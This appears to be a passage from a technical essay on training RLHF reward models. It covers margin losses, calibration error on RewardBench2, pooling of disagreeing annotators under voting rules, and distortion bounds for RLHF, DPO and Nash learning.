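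Fang and colleagues also found a benefit from adaptive margins. They set the margin in their reward model for role-playing chatbots according to the model's confidence that the chosen response is better, and they report a 13% improvement in preference ranking over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Their method also adds automatically selected training data, so the margin may not account for all of the gain.

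### What the margin does to probabilities

A margin exaggerates preferences, as softmax-margin does under the 0-1 cost. If we minimise the shifted logistic loss and then read the score difference as a Bradley-Terry probability, we get these values:

| True share preferring A | No margin | Margin 0.7 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

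If the margin varies between pairs, two equally contested comparisons can appear to differ in strength just because the responses in one pair are less alike.

We can undo this for a single pair if we know the margin, but fitting several pairs with one score per response is harder. In the earlier example, 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. With a margin of 0.7, the loss on each of these pairs is minimised by a score difference of 1.89, and the loss on A and C by a difference of 3.43. Since the first two differences add up to 3.78, no set of scores minimises the loss on every pair, even though the data follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

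A developer who only wants to pick the better of two responses may not mind this exaggeration. In RLHF, however, the size of the reward difference determines how much the language model changes. With λ = 0.1, a 60% preference for A multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by about 58 if the reward model is trained without a margin, and by about 416 if it is trained with a margin of 0.7. Increasing λ can offset an exaggeration that is the same for every pair, but not one that varies from pair to pair.

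Mohri and Zhong measured ranking accuracy and win rates but not probability calibration, so their experiments show only the benefits of the margin.

### How well calibrated are trained reward models?

Minimising the logistic loss gives calibrated probabilities only in ideal conditions, so researchers have to test the trained models. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes every pair in both orders when computing ECE. Data sets often list the preferred response first, and testing only that order would make the observed frequency 100% in every bin.

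Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, evaluated the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench2 leaderboard. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct. Each remaining prompt has four responses, one of them correct, and a softmax of the four rewards gives the model's probability that each response is best. The researchers pooled these probabilities over all prompts and response positions, divided them into ten bins of equal width and computed the expected calibration error (ECE).

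Models with better calibration tended to have higher accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two because a small slip can make a whole response wrong.

The method's published formula divides each reward by the sum of all four rewards, which is correct only if "reward" means the exponentiated score. For raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and -1, the softmax gives 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, while dividing by the sum gives 100%, 50%, 0% and -50%.

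The benchmark also tests a different kind of calibration from the one log-loss should produce. Its labels record which response is correct, not how many people prefer it. If 70% of people like a flattering but false answer, a reward model that predicts exactly 70% will look overconfident on RewardBench2. But a useless model that gives all four responses the same reward predicts 25% every time and has an ECE of zero.

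Published numbers for another kind of reward model show how large the errors can be. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests models that predict a quality rating on the original RewardBench, grouping the ratings into bad, normal and good:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B (baseline) | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.04% | 10.62% |
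| Ordinal reward model with extra fine-tuning | 90.90% | 5.18% |

An ECE of 26.72% means stated confidence and actual frequency differ by about 27 percentage points on average. These errors concern quality ratings, so we cannot compare them directly with errors in Bradley-Terry probabilities.

### When annotators disagree

Reward models usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one score per response. The pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle. Minimising the logistic loss gives all three responses the same reward, which predicts an even split on every pair. Any rewards that differ by at most 1 minimise the hinge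 loss, so minimising it can produce any ranking of the three.

Pooling can also go wrong without a cycle. Let 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, with each pair compared equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so it is the majority's choice against either. These are the fitted rewards, with C set to zero:

| Response | Comparisons won | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
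|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 | 0.53 | 1 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimising the logistic or squared loss ranks B first, and minimising the hinge loss leaves A and B tied. The ranking B, A, C contradicts 33% of the comparisons, while A, B, C contradicts only 27%. So none of the three losses reliably minimises the ranking error here, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the score each response can have. Each loss would give the right order for every pair if the three score differences could be set independently, but the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

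Minimizing the logistic loss ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, known in voting theory as their Borda score. At the minimum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by wins. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, credit this observation to Siththaranjan and co-authors.

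Choosing B is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of annotators rank A last. But the choice depends on which responses are in the data. If we remove C, A wins by 60 to 40. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes smooth losses modelled on other voting rules, including Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Kemeny's rule puts A first in the example. However, the smooth Kemeny loss is not convex and does not recover how strongly people prefer one response to another.

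Gölz and colleagues ask how much pooling can reduce average satisfaction. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes Bradley-Terry choices with inverse temperature β. They define a method's distortion as the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user provides one comparison. With β = 5, suppose 20% of users have utility 1 for A and 0 for B, while the other 80% have utility 0.1 for B and 0 for A. The first group almost always chooses A and the second chooses B 62% of the time, so the comparisons split evenly, although A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. Choice probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the minority's much stronger preference has too little effect on the totals.

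Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 in this setting. Without a penalty for deviating from the reference model, RLHF has a worst-case distortion between roughly β and a multiple of β². If the policy must stay close to the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, and DPO has the same distortion in their analysis. The exponential example relies on annotators mostly comparing responses with one that the reference model hardly ever produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but assigns inaccurate rewards to the two responses that matter.

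In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond with a more detailed analysis of RLHF with clipped rewards, and in their subtitle they call RLHF a decent utilitarian aligner. They focus on the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the language model produces before RLHF.

Nash learning from human feedback uses no scalar reward. It looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average in pairwise comparisons. With no limit on the policy, it would choose A in the 60-40 example and each response a third of the time in the cycle. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion matches the lower bound of about β/2, with or without a limit on the distance from the reference model.

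Pairwise probabilities can hide disagreement even when they are all correct. In an example adapted from Thies and colleagues, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them C, B, A, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. Every pair splits 50-50, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each is the favourite of a third of people, but only a sixth put B first. A population divided evenly among all six orders would produce the same pairwise data, and a developer could distinguish the two populations only by asking the same person for more than one comparison.
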